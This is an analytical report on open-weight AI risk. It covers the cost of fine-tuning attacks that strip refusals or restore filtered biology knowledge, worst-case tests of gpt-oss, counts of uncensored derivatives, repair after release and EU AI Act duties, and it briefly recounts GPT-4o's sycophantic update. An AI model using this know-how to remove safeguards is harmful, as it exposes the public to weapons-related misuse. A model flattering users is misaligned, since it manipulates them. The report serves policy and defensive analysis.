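O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack on their filtered models ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. A rough estimate of the computing cost is $200, which may be too high. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 1.3 × 10¹⁹ for this attack. One Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, would need about nine hours at 40% of its top speed, at a cost of a few tens of dollars. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also gives a cost of tens of dollars. The calculations below use $200, the figure more favourable to the defence.

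An attacker could spend $200 on that attack without fully undoing the filter, though a better attack might need fewer steps. Removing refusals costs even less, since a few dozen examples can be enough.

The most anyone would pay to break a safeguard is the cost of training a comparable model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained each model on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack used. At the same price per token, a new model would cost about $360,000. The maximum is probably lower, because an attacker can skip most of the training unrelated to the intended harm. It falls to almost nothing once somebody else publishes an equally capable model without the safeguard.

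### How fast the price falls

Suppose a defender wants to keep the price above an attacker's budget *B* for *T* years, while costs fall by a factor *r* each year. Breaking the safeguard today must then cost at least

*B* × *r*ᵀ.

Hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, for a combined gain of 4.2-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain from algorithms at about sixfold a year, which raises the combined gain to 8.4-fold. The table shows what each combined rate implies for a budget of $10,000 and a delay of three years.

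| Yearly fall in cost | Price needed today | *k* needed for a 700-billion-parameter model | Delay bought by each tenfold rise in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (hardware only) | $27,400 | 1.07 | 6.8 years |
| 4.2-fold | $741,000 | 1.78 | 1.6 years |
| 8.4-fold | $5.9 million | 2.24 | 1.1 years |

At the two faster rates, a safeguard could keep out an attacker with $10,000 for three years only if removing it initially cost more than the $360,000 needed to train O'Brien and colleagues' whole model again. No safeguard on a model of that size could meet that requirement, because an attacker could retrain the model instead.

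A larger model might do better, and *k* describes by how much. If an attack on a model with *N*₀ parameters costs *C*₀, assume that an attack on one with *N* parameters costs

*C* = *C*₀ × (*N*/*N*₀)ᵏ.

Here *C*₀ is $200 and *N*₀ is 7 billion. The cost of a training step is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so *k* is 1 if a larger model takes the same number of steps to break. A 700-billion-parameter model would then cost $20,000 to attack. The number of steps would also have to grow to reach the prices in the table, by a factor of 1.4 at the slowest rate, 37 at the middle rate and almost 300 at the fastest.

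Nobody appears to have measured *k* for any safeguard, and it could easily be below 1. Larger models learn more from each example, and they may be better at inferring missing knowledge from related material. If *k* were 0.8, the attack would cost about $8,000, and the attacker with $10,000 could afford it on the day of release.

The faster rates probably overstate how quickly the price of an attack falls, because much of the progress in algorithms goes into new models that need less computing from the start. An attacker working on old weights can use better training methods and better-chosen data, but can't swap in a new architecture without retraining. The cost of training an equivalent model from scratch, which sets an upper limit on the price of an attack, does fall at the full rate. Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model that predicts DNA sequences instead of text, cost very roughly $10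 million to train. The cost of training its equal would fall below $100,000 after 14 years if only hardware improved, after a little over three years at the 4.2-fold rate, and after a little over two years at the 8.4-fold rate.

### Costs the estimate leaves out

The $200 covers one successful run. *TamperBench* tried 40 combinations of settings for each kind of training attack, and 40 full-length runs would cost $8,000. An attacker can spend less by stopping unpromising runs early or copying settings that somebody else has published.

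Data for fine-tuning may be harder to obtain than computing power. Wallace and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss for dangerous uses, note that assembling some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice probably has. But, as with a model, only one person needs to make the dataset and share it.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish four groups by skill and resources: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. They consider the interaction between these groups more important than any one group, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and release the result to ordinary users. They add that the largest open models take substantial computing and expertise to run,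 which limits who can use even a modified copy on their own machines.

AI agents now do much of the engineering that fine-tuning requires, so attackers need less skill than they did when most of these safeguards appeared. An attacker can use one model to help remove another's safeguards.

How much a safeguard deters an attacker also depends on the attacker's other expenses. If a biological weapon would cost somebody $100,000 in equipment and materials, a safeguard that costs $10,000 to remove raises the total by a tenth. It deters only people who could have raised $100,000 but not $110,000. Someone who wants only a few forbidden answers has no other expenses, so removing the safeguard accounts for the entire cost.

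The attacks in these experiments restore scores on multiple-choice tests. Restoring a model's ability to help with a real weapon could take much more training, or very little if the test poorly measured what the filter had removed.

### What OpenAI got out of gpt-oss

A developer can instead assume that the safeguards will fail and test what an attacker could then do with the model. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make its 120-billion-parameter version as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

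Researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for compliance, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero and left general ability intact. For biology, they added specialist tasks and trained the model to use a web browser better.

On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of approximately 20%. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built a dataset to improve that skill.

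The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help creating known threats. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat a version of o3 without refusals by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

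On most of the internal biology tests, at least one earlier open model (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3) scored at or near the level of gpt-oss without fine-tuning or browsing. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune these competitors, so the comparison probably makes gpt-oss look like a larger step than it was. Even a perfect safeguard on gpt-oss alone would therefore have kept little capability from an attacker who could download one of the other models.

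The fine-tuning achieved very little in cybersecurity. The team trained the model on 264 exercises from security competitions, but its gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error. None of the models, including o3, completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. One reason is that gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing found something useful only 4% of the time, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

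Ordinary tests revealed most of what gpt-oss could do in cybersecurity, but refusals hid some of its ability in biology. Omitting a worst-case test is therefore more serious in areas where a model normally refuses.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk without significantly advancing the frontier, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead. The test was unusually demanding, but OpenAI was judging its own product, and the team lists ways the test may have fallen short of the true worst case. The training data was fairly small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried further pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out. Attackers can also apply methods invented after August 2025 to the same weights.

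Comparing each release with existing models could also miss a gradual rise to a dangerous level of capability, because each model may be only slightly more capable than the last. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

### How the danger grows with model size

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* compares models with and without their safeguards across a wide range of sizes, from 1 to 405 billion parameters for Llama 3 and from 0.5 to 72 billion for Qwen 2.5. It estimates a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" as

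share of dangerous requests answered × accuracy on WMDP.

The safety gap is how much this product rises when the safeguards come off.

The Llama models typically answered fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons as released, and up to 95% after their safeguards were removed. Their accuracy on the WMDP biology questions hardly changed, so the safeguards had made the models refuse requests without reducing their knowledge. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest. If both answered 95% of requests, their scores (accuracy multiplied by the share of requests answered) would be 0.52 and 0.81. Before removal, most of the models scored below 0.05, so tests of the released versions gave almost no sign that the larger ones were more dangerous.

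The product understates how much knowledge grows with model size because it includes correct guesses. A model that answered 95% of requests and guessed blindly on the four-option questions would still have a product of 0.24. The largest model's accuracy is 60 points above chance, twice the smallest's 30, but its product is only about one and a half times as large. The toolkit's developers acknowledge that the product may also overestimate the danger, because a model may be less accurate on dangerous questions than on the mostly harmless ones in WMDP.

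Fine-tuning the models on 51 harmful examples lowered the rated quality of their answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points. The larger models, which have the most knowledge, lost the least. Editing the weights without training did not materially lower answer quality, so an attacker doesn't have to accept a worse model.

These results cover two model families with ordinary safety training. It is unknown whether the gap also widens with size in models built to withstand tampering. If it does, a larger model's safeguards would have to be harder to remove to offer the same protection, because an attacker would gain more by removing them.

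### Which developers report tampering tests

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* surveyed the documentation of ten language-model families released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organisations. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned training against tampering. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tampering tests, and the survey found none for the image and video models it covered. Developers may have run tests that they did not report.

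Experts increasingly expect such tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that assessing the worst case for an open model requires analysing it under malicious fine-tuning, but that nobody knows how to do this rigorously. Tse and colleagues say worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning is necessary before release. Their framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models. GLM-4.5 was among the models in the 2025 survey with no reported tampering test. For the later GLM-5.3, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights last. Staging a release this way leaves time for a tampering test but isn't a substitute for one.

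Mistral, a French developer, did something similar in October 2026 with Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. Before publishing the weights, it gave security companies, vetted partners and state authorities a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. This is closer to a worst-case test than testing the released model would be, because the testers could see some of what its refusals would hide.

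The safety figure Mistral published with the weights is of the older kind, which measures how often the unmodified model refuses. The released model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The difference matters to people who use these models unchanged or rely on a host that does, but it would probably matter very little to someone who strips out the refusals, judging by how readily the Llama models answered once theirs were removed.

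Amazon (2026) introduced its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December with scores for coding and agentic work, which do not measure what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. The survey of developers' documentation predates Ergo and the 2026 models from Kimi and DeepSeek, so it is unclear how many of these models went through anything like OpenAI's test.

### What a delay is worth, and whom a price deters

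A delay helps defenders only if they use it. Software companies can fix a known flaw in days or weeks, so even a few months could be valuable in cybersecurity. It takes much longer to get every DNA synthesis company to screen its customers' orders. Tse and colleagues list such screening among the measures that raise "societal resilience", a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harms caused by AI. They say that open models can speed up these defences because defenders can adapt and run the models themselves, but whether the risk falls depends on whether defenders or attackers move faster.

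The delay also ends for everyone once one person pays to remove the safeguards and shares the result. Suppose 1,000 teams could afford to strip a model, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of doing so and publishing the copy. The chance that at least one does is 86%. If a higher price made each team ten times less likely to do it, that chance would fall to 18%. Making removal more expensive is therefore worthwhile even if it doesn't stop the most determined attacker, as long as it deters most people who would strip a model for fun or reputation and then give it away. It does much less to deter a group that is already paying for a laboratory and doesn't intend to share the model.

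People who remove safeguards by accident never consider what removal costs, so in their case the number of training steps a safeguard survives matters more than the dollar cost of removing it. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on discharge summaries, for example, the training data contains nothing about weapons. A safeguard on dangerous knowledge that would cost $200 to remove deliberately could therefore easily last as long as the hospital keeps the model, even if the model's refusals do not.

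## Observations of released models: who can repair a copy

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and monitored early use over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours. The repair required no action from ChatGPT's users, who numbered 500 million according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

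Four months later, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss. People now download the larger version more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In the model's documentation, OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune it to bypass refusals, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access. OpenAI could take down its own download page and publish a corrected version, but existing copies would keep working.

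Because OpenAI controls GPT-4o centrally, it could damage the model for all users and then repair it for all of them two days later. People who run their own copy of an open-weight model can decline any update, which protects them from bad updates but also lets them refuse good ones.

Central control is also weaker when customers have to change their own software. For *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes that moved projects off models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and matched 3,933 of them to official shutdown dates. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimated that 82% came after the shutdown. The median change came 158 days after the provider's announcement. Longer notice helped, as about 13% of changes were late when OpenAI gave a year's warning, compared with 89% for Anthropic's notices of two to four months.

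These figures cover only projects that did eventually move, and many of the late ones may not have been in active use. Still, they suggest how slowly people might respond to a notice that their open model needs repair. In the invented example, Model A, which recovers well, was safer than the more resistant Model B only if repair came within the first fifth of a copy's working life. If repair took 158 days, the copy would have to stay in use for more than two years for Model A to be safer. The real delay would probably be longer, because an unsafe model keeps working, unlike a retired one.

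### What each party can detect and repair

| Party | Can it detect lost safety? | Can it repair the copy? | Does it have a reason to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | only in copies that others share | no, but it can publish a corrected model | usually |
| Careful modifier | yes | yes | yes |
| Careless modifier | yes, but runs no test | yes | yes, but doesn't know it |
| Malicious modifier | yes | yes | no |
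| Host | yes, in models it runs | yes, for all its users at once | depends on what it sells |
| User of a hosted model | sometimes, from the answers | no, but can switch to another model | yes, unless they want harmful answers |

Anyone who can run a model can test it for damage with little effort. Model A answered 5% of harmful requests on release and 40% after fine-tuning. Suppose someone asks a copy ten harmful questions and treats two or more answers as a sign of damage. If the answers are independent, this test flags the damaged copy 95% of the time and the undamaged one 9% of the time. It would miss misbehaviour that appears only in contexts resembling the fine-tuning data.

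The original developer has a harder task, because it would have to test other people's copies. Hugging Face held about 700,000 language models in June 2024, and each takes at least ten minutes to install. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that testing them all wasn't feasible. Installing them would take one machine about 13 years, but 1,000 machines could do it in five days, so a large company could manage it. It still couldn't test copies that people keep private.

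Developers of open-weight models also lose the evidence they would get from watching people use them. OpenAI's automated tests and small user trial of the GPT-4o update had looked good. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The problem became clear only once all users had the update and OpenAI could see how it was behaving. When an open model misbehaves on many private machines, nobody is in a position to put the complaints together.

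Users who reach a model through a host see only its answers and may not know which model produced them. They can complain or leave, but they can't change the weights. Users who run a model on their own machine can do anything a modifier can, if they have the skill.

### Whether repair needs central control

A repair requires control only of the copy being repaired, which the hospital has. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues argue that defences applied during or after fine-tuning presuppose central control, and so mainly suit companies that fine-tune and run models for customers. Central control instead determines how many copies a single decision reaches. It brought the repair rate *p* for GPT-4o close to one within days, whereas the rate for an open model depends on thousands of separate decisions.

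Hosts are a partial exception. A host runs one copy for many people, so it can repair or replace that copy for all of them, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Some hosts don't want to restore a model's refusals because the lack of refusals is what they are selling. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of models whose makers have removed refusals, describes Venice.ai, a commercial service that offers 144 models. Venice.ai commissioned a version of a Mistral model that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of the time. Other people then made 73 repackaged copies of it.

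A host willing to repair an open-weight model can still lose customers who prefer the unrepaired version, because they can take the original weights to a competitor. Customers mostly seem to accept what their provider offers when they can't get the old model elsewhere. In Kim's study, where no other provider offered the retired models, only 8% of the projects that named a replacement moved to a different provider.

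### How many derivatives there are

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees from the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The trees are based on what uploaders wrote about each model's parent, so they omit undeclared relationships. A third of the models had no model card, the page that describes a model and its risks. Documentation also tended to get shorter with each generation, which leaves later users with less information about earlier modifications.

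The family of models descended from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 includes 146 derivatives over several generations. Only 18 of them modify IBM's model directly, and the other 128 modify somebody else's derivative. If IBM corrected the original, most of the people who made these derivatives would have to wait for another modifier to adopt the correction before they could adopt it themselves.

The largest families are far bigger. Alibaba's Qwen models had 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to the platform's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research. Between 180 and 210 new ones appeared each day in the first seven months of the year. Alibaba put the number at more than 300,000 in a statement reported by Fortune (2026), perhaps because it counted other platforms too. At ten minutes each, two machines could install a day's new Qwen derivatives, though testing them would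 take longer. A platform could therefore run a basic safety check on new uploads much more easily than on everything it already holds.

Use is much more concentrated than these numbers suggest. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. A developer who corrects one of those models can reach many future downloaders with a single upload.

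Downloads, however, are an imperfect measure of use. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the platform's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, leaving 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Models from before 2023 still had a disproportionate share, because outdated software keeps loading them automatically without really using them. For many comparisons, the team therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old.

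By that measure, three groups that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Many of their conversions involve quantisation, so these groups could test models and apply a repair such as Q-realign while compressing them. No published repair study has tried this at that scale.

The same records don't show how concentrated use is among hosts, because a host may download a model once and serve it to thousands of people. Longpre and colleagues considered figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, but rejected them because they covered too narrow a range of users and models.

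### Copies with their safeguards removed

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for terms that suggest removed safeguards, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through the accounts of 15 prolific producers. A language model classified 12,360 of the 17,727 results as relevant. They date from January 2024 to early March 2026.

| Type of upload | Number |
|---|---|
| Original models with safeguards removed | 3,471 |
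| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

There are about 2.4 compressed copies for each original, and three accounts made 52% of the copies. At least 1,055 accounts had removed safeguards themselves, and most of these had published only one such model. New originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after an automated tool appeared in late 2025.

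10a Labs concludes that taking down an original model hardly reduces its availability, and that acting against the few large repackagers would have more effect. One of the three largest accounts, which had made 936 of the compressed copies, is no longer on Hugging Face. 10a Labs says copies persist elsewhere but gives no count, so the effect of losing such an account is unclear. Other people could take over the work, since compressing a model is easy.

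The large repackagers differ in ways that matter for repair. Models without safeguards made up 80% of one account's output and 74% of another's, but only 6% for the third, an account that had converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds. The third might well accept an automatic safety check, but someone who picks out models because they lack refusals presumably wouldn't.

These counts are rough. Nobody checked the language model's classifications against human judgement, and a search for telltale words misses models whose uploaders hid what they changed. The totals also count uploads, so they may include the same weights more than once. Some models may be less compliant than advertised. 10a Labs summarises a 2025 study by Sokhansanj, which found that 8,608 such models answered 74.1% of unsafe requests on average.

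Lin and colleagues identified models without safeguards by using relationships between models instead of names. They linked 17,104 language models to their parents and training data, labelled a small set by hand, and trained a program to infer the remaining labels. For example, if a model had toxic training data and a parent without safeguards, the program could infer that the model lacked safeguards too. It identified 11,598 models without safeguards, and all 84 that the team sampled and tested lacked them.

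That total resembles the 12,360 from 10a Labs, but the two studies counted different things. Lin and colleagues included models that had never had safeguards, such as the original Mistral 7B, which had been downloaded over 19 million times, so their total is a poor estimate of how often people remove safeguards. Their study is better evidence of how models spread, since a third of the models it identified were also on at least one of five other platforms. Hugging Face acts against such models only when users report them, and removing a model there doesn't affect copies on other sites.

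### Whether a correction spreads

A software security fix protects only the people who install it. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compares how GitHub projects maintain the AI models they use with how they maintain ordinary software libraries. It examines 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from 310 projects.

| | AI models | Software libraries |
|---|---|---|
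| Release pairs with any change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Additions, as a share of changes | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Replacements by a different model or library | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Updates to a newer version | not counted | 38.9% |

Projects mostly add new models without removing old ones. They replaced one model with another in 25 of the 2,814 release pairs, or 0.9%. If a developer published a corrected model under a new name, probably few projects would switch to it soon.

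The comparison has limits. The study wouldn't record a correction published under the model's old name, although software that fetches the model by name might pick it up automatically. Many of the models are also small, older ones that classify text or images. And a project can't adopt a correction that nobody has published, so the low replacement rate may reflect a lack of corrections as well as a lack of interest.

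Nobody appears to have measured how often modifiers rebuild their derivatives after a developer corrects the base model. Rebuilding takes more work than updating a software library, because the modifier has to fine-tune the corrected model again and check the result. If half of modifiers did this in each generation, a correction would reach half of the first generation of derivatives but only one in sixteen of the fourth.

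### Tools for finding copies that need repair

Someone who wants to warn the owners of damaged copies must first find the copies. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, shows whether the file differs from the original, but it can't identify where a changed file came from. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes three kinds of tool that might help.

A watermark is a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its model. Some watermarks are added as the model generates output, so anyone running the model can switch them off. Others are built into the weights, as either an unusual behaviour or a faint pattern in the weights' values. Compression, fine-tuning, merging and pruning can make current watermarks undetectable. This is a serious weakness here, because a model that needs repair has usually undergone at least one of these changes.

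Ancestry inference compares models' weights. Statistical tests can determine whether two models were trained independently, and other methods can reconstruct a family tree without relying on what uploaders declare. Comparing every pair among 1.86 million models would take about 1.7 trillion tests, but a developer looking only for derivatives of one model would need at most 1.86 million, and each takes little compute. The methods work poorly on merged models, which have several parents, and on models of a different design trained to imitate the original. They also haven't been shown to work against people who deliberately hide a model's origin.

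Proof of training uses cryptography to record how someone trained a model. A modifier could use it to prove that a derivative received a particular repair without revealing private training data. However, it requires far too much computation for models with billions of parameters, and current methods can verify only simple facts, such as whether the training included certain data. Even a valid proof that someone ran a repair wouldn't show that the repair worked.

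Knowing a model's ancestry doesn't reveal whether it is still safe, so someone would also have to test each copy. The tools are most useful for reaching people who modify models carelessly and share the results openly. A developer could find these derivatives, test them and send their owners a warning and a repair. No developer mentioned using any of these tools for safety in the documentation surveyed for the review.

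### Staged release

Before publication, the developer holds every copy and can correct them all. In a staged release, the developer extends that period by gradually giving more people access while keeping control of the weights. The same survey found no mention of staged release either, though Z.AI and Mistral have since used versions of it.

The simplest approach is to offer the model through the developer's own service first. The developer can then see how people use it and withdraw it if necessary. Another is split deployment, where users run part of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. However, users may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and constant communication with the server slows the model down. Developers could also lock a model to approved hardware, or encrypt it so that it runs only with their help. But secure hardware is hard to supply widely, and current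 encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters.

A service that lets customers fine-tune the model without downloading it would be the most informative stage for studying accidental damage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that a developer using such a service as a trial would normally leave the training data unrestricted, to observe realistic misuse. The developer could also test each customer's model before and after fine-tuning. This would show how often hospitals and other ordinary customers accidentally weaken a model's safety, and whether a standard repair restores it, while the developer could still improve the original weights.

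The GPT-4o case suggests that a short trial may not be enough. OpenAI's trial with a small number of users gave favourable results because it didn't measure the right thing. The company later said it would add tests for flattery and consider an extra testing phase for volunteers. It postponed releasing the gpt-oss weights until August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that July that the model needed more safety tests, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

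A longer trial delays release, and a competitor may publish a similar model in the meantime. No trial can reveal attacks that nobody has invented yet.

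## Laws and risk frameworks: who must act after release

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places its duties for general-purpose AI models on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. For an open-weight model, the provider is normally the original developer. According to European Commission guidelines (2025), the developer remains the provider when it uploads the weights to somebody else's website. Developers outside Europe have the same duties unless they clearly exclude the EU from a model's distribution. In that case, whoever builds the model into a system for the EU market becomes its provider.

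### Open models with and without systemic risk

The provider's duties depend mainly on how much computation went into training. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations matches the most advanced models and poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The Commission can also designate models below that level as posing systemic risk.

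Providers of open models without systemic risk have few obligations. The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page exempts them from two documentation duties, one toward the authorities and one toward companies that build on their models. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A provider could meet both requirements even if ten steps of fine-tuning removed the model's refusals.

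A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it without payment. The licence may still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. A malicious user can ignore such a clause, and Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions often disappear when people upload derivatives.

Models with systemic risk get no exemption for being open. Their providers must evaluate them, test them against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has enforced them, with the power to fine, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

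A developer can't avoid the systemic-risk category by pointing to a model's safeguards. The guidelines accept evidence that a model lacks the most advanced capabilities, but they treat safeguards only as a way to meet the duty to reduce risk, so even a perfectly tamper-resistant model would stay in the category.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the modifier doesn't know the original's training computation and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

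Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the test depends only on the amounts of data. At six operations per parameter per token, a developer who trained a 100-billion-parameter model with exactly 10²⁵ operations used 16.7 trillion tokens. A modifier would have to use more than 5.6 trillion to become a provider.

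| Modification | Tokens | The limit is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing refusals: 10 passes over one example of 100 tokens | 1,000 | 5.6 billion |
| Removing refusals: 3 passes over 1,500 examples of 500 tokens | 2.25 million | 2.5 million |
| Relearning filtered biology: O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack | 305 million | 18,000 |

The lengths of the examples are assumptions, but even a hundredfold error would not change the conclusion. Forty runs of the longest attack would still fall short of the limit by a factor of about 450. At the earlier price of $200 for 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, reaching the limit would cost about $50 million. Removing refusals by editing the weights directly takes almost no training computation.

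The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and calls it mainly forward-looking. It says a very large modification should shift responsibility because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how it will change the systemic risk. This suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of small modifications, including the removal of refusals, which takes little compute, and should allow for them before release.

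The test fits awkwardly with the principle behind it, because stripping the refusals from a very capable model could change its systemic risk significantly while using a tiny fraction of the threshold compute. The guidelines aren't binding, the one-third figure is only indicative, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the Act means. But the Commission seems unlikely to pursue people who make small modifications, since the FAQ says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the one-third threshold.

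Some modifiers might not be covered even above the limit. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines putting a model on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. An amateur who removes a model's safeguards and gives it away may not be engaged in commercial activity.

The high limit lets the hospital fine-tune a model on discharge summaries, and repair it afterwards, without taking on a model provider's duties. But the rule also gives the hospital no reason to check whether the model's refusals survived. If the hospital builds the model into an AI *system*, it may become the provider of that system and have separate duties. The Act defines post-market monitoring for AI systems to include looking for any need for immediate corrective action, which is much closer to requiring recovery than the rules on modifying models are.

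### What recall can mean for downloaded weights

Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict the availability of a released model, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93* page, version current on 27 July 2026). It may also request measures to reduce risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level. Before making a request, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may discuss the matter with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding.

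The Act defines recall and withdrawal for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawing a system means trying to stop it from reaching the market, and the developer of an open-weight model could do the equivalent by deleting its own download page. Recalling a system covers "any measure aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or its disabling (the definition also appears in the amended text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* page). A developer cannot do any of these three things to copies on other people's machines.

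The word "aiming" might allow a weaker form of recall. If a court applied the same definition to models, a developer could perhaps comply by warning known downloaders, asking hosts to stop offering the model and publishing a corrected version, even if many copies stayed in use. The definition also covers only systems supplied to "deployers", which excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a model recall might likewise not be meant to reach private individuals' copies.

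Article 93 also applies only to providers. A website that only stores other people's models is not their provider under the guidelines, and the maker of a stripped copy usually isn't one either. So the Commission apparently can't use this article to make either of them remove the copy.

For accidental damage, a request for risk-reducing measures could be more useful than a recall. A developer could publish a test for lost refusals and a ready-made repair, and a hospital that learned of them would have good reason to use both.

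### How much resistance the Code of Practice requires

Providers can demonstrate that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". It gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of such pressure and tells signatories to take the method of release into account. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring resistance to modification, but the Code's main text doesn't specify how many training steps, attempts or dollars a safeguard must withstand.

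Signatories may release a model only if they judge its systemic risk acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people disabling the safeguards. They must also report how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities. A developer could therefore justify publishing a model with weak safeguards if the model would pose an acceptable risk without them. Otherwise, the developer would need evidence that the safeguards would withstand attempts to remove them, which no current method seems able to provide.

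The Code's examples of suitable measures include filtering training data, delaying publication of the weights, and giving other people tools to reduce the risk. A repair kit for people who modify the model could count as such a tool, though the Code doesn't mention one.

After release, signatories must keep gathering information. Samwald and colleagues suggest watching software repositories and public forums, and signatories must make it easier for modifiers and users to report serious incidents. A signatory must report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within ten for a death. The developer may learn through these duties that a derivative is dangerous, but they give it no way to change the derivative. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the Code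 again requires the signatory to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

The duty to protect a model's weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them. It also doesn't apply to a model less capable than one already public, so each more capable open release can relax the security commitments for the closed models it surpasses, including other companies' models.

### What the two 2026 frameworks recommend

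Tse and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* offers recommendations instead of legal duties. It sorts releases into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable both for the model as released and for later versions, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. The developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures by developers and hosting platforms. The developer should stage or restrict access.
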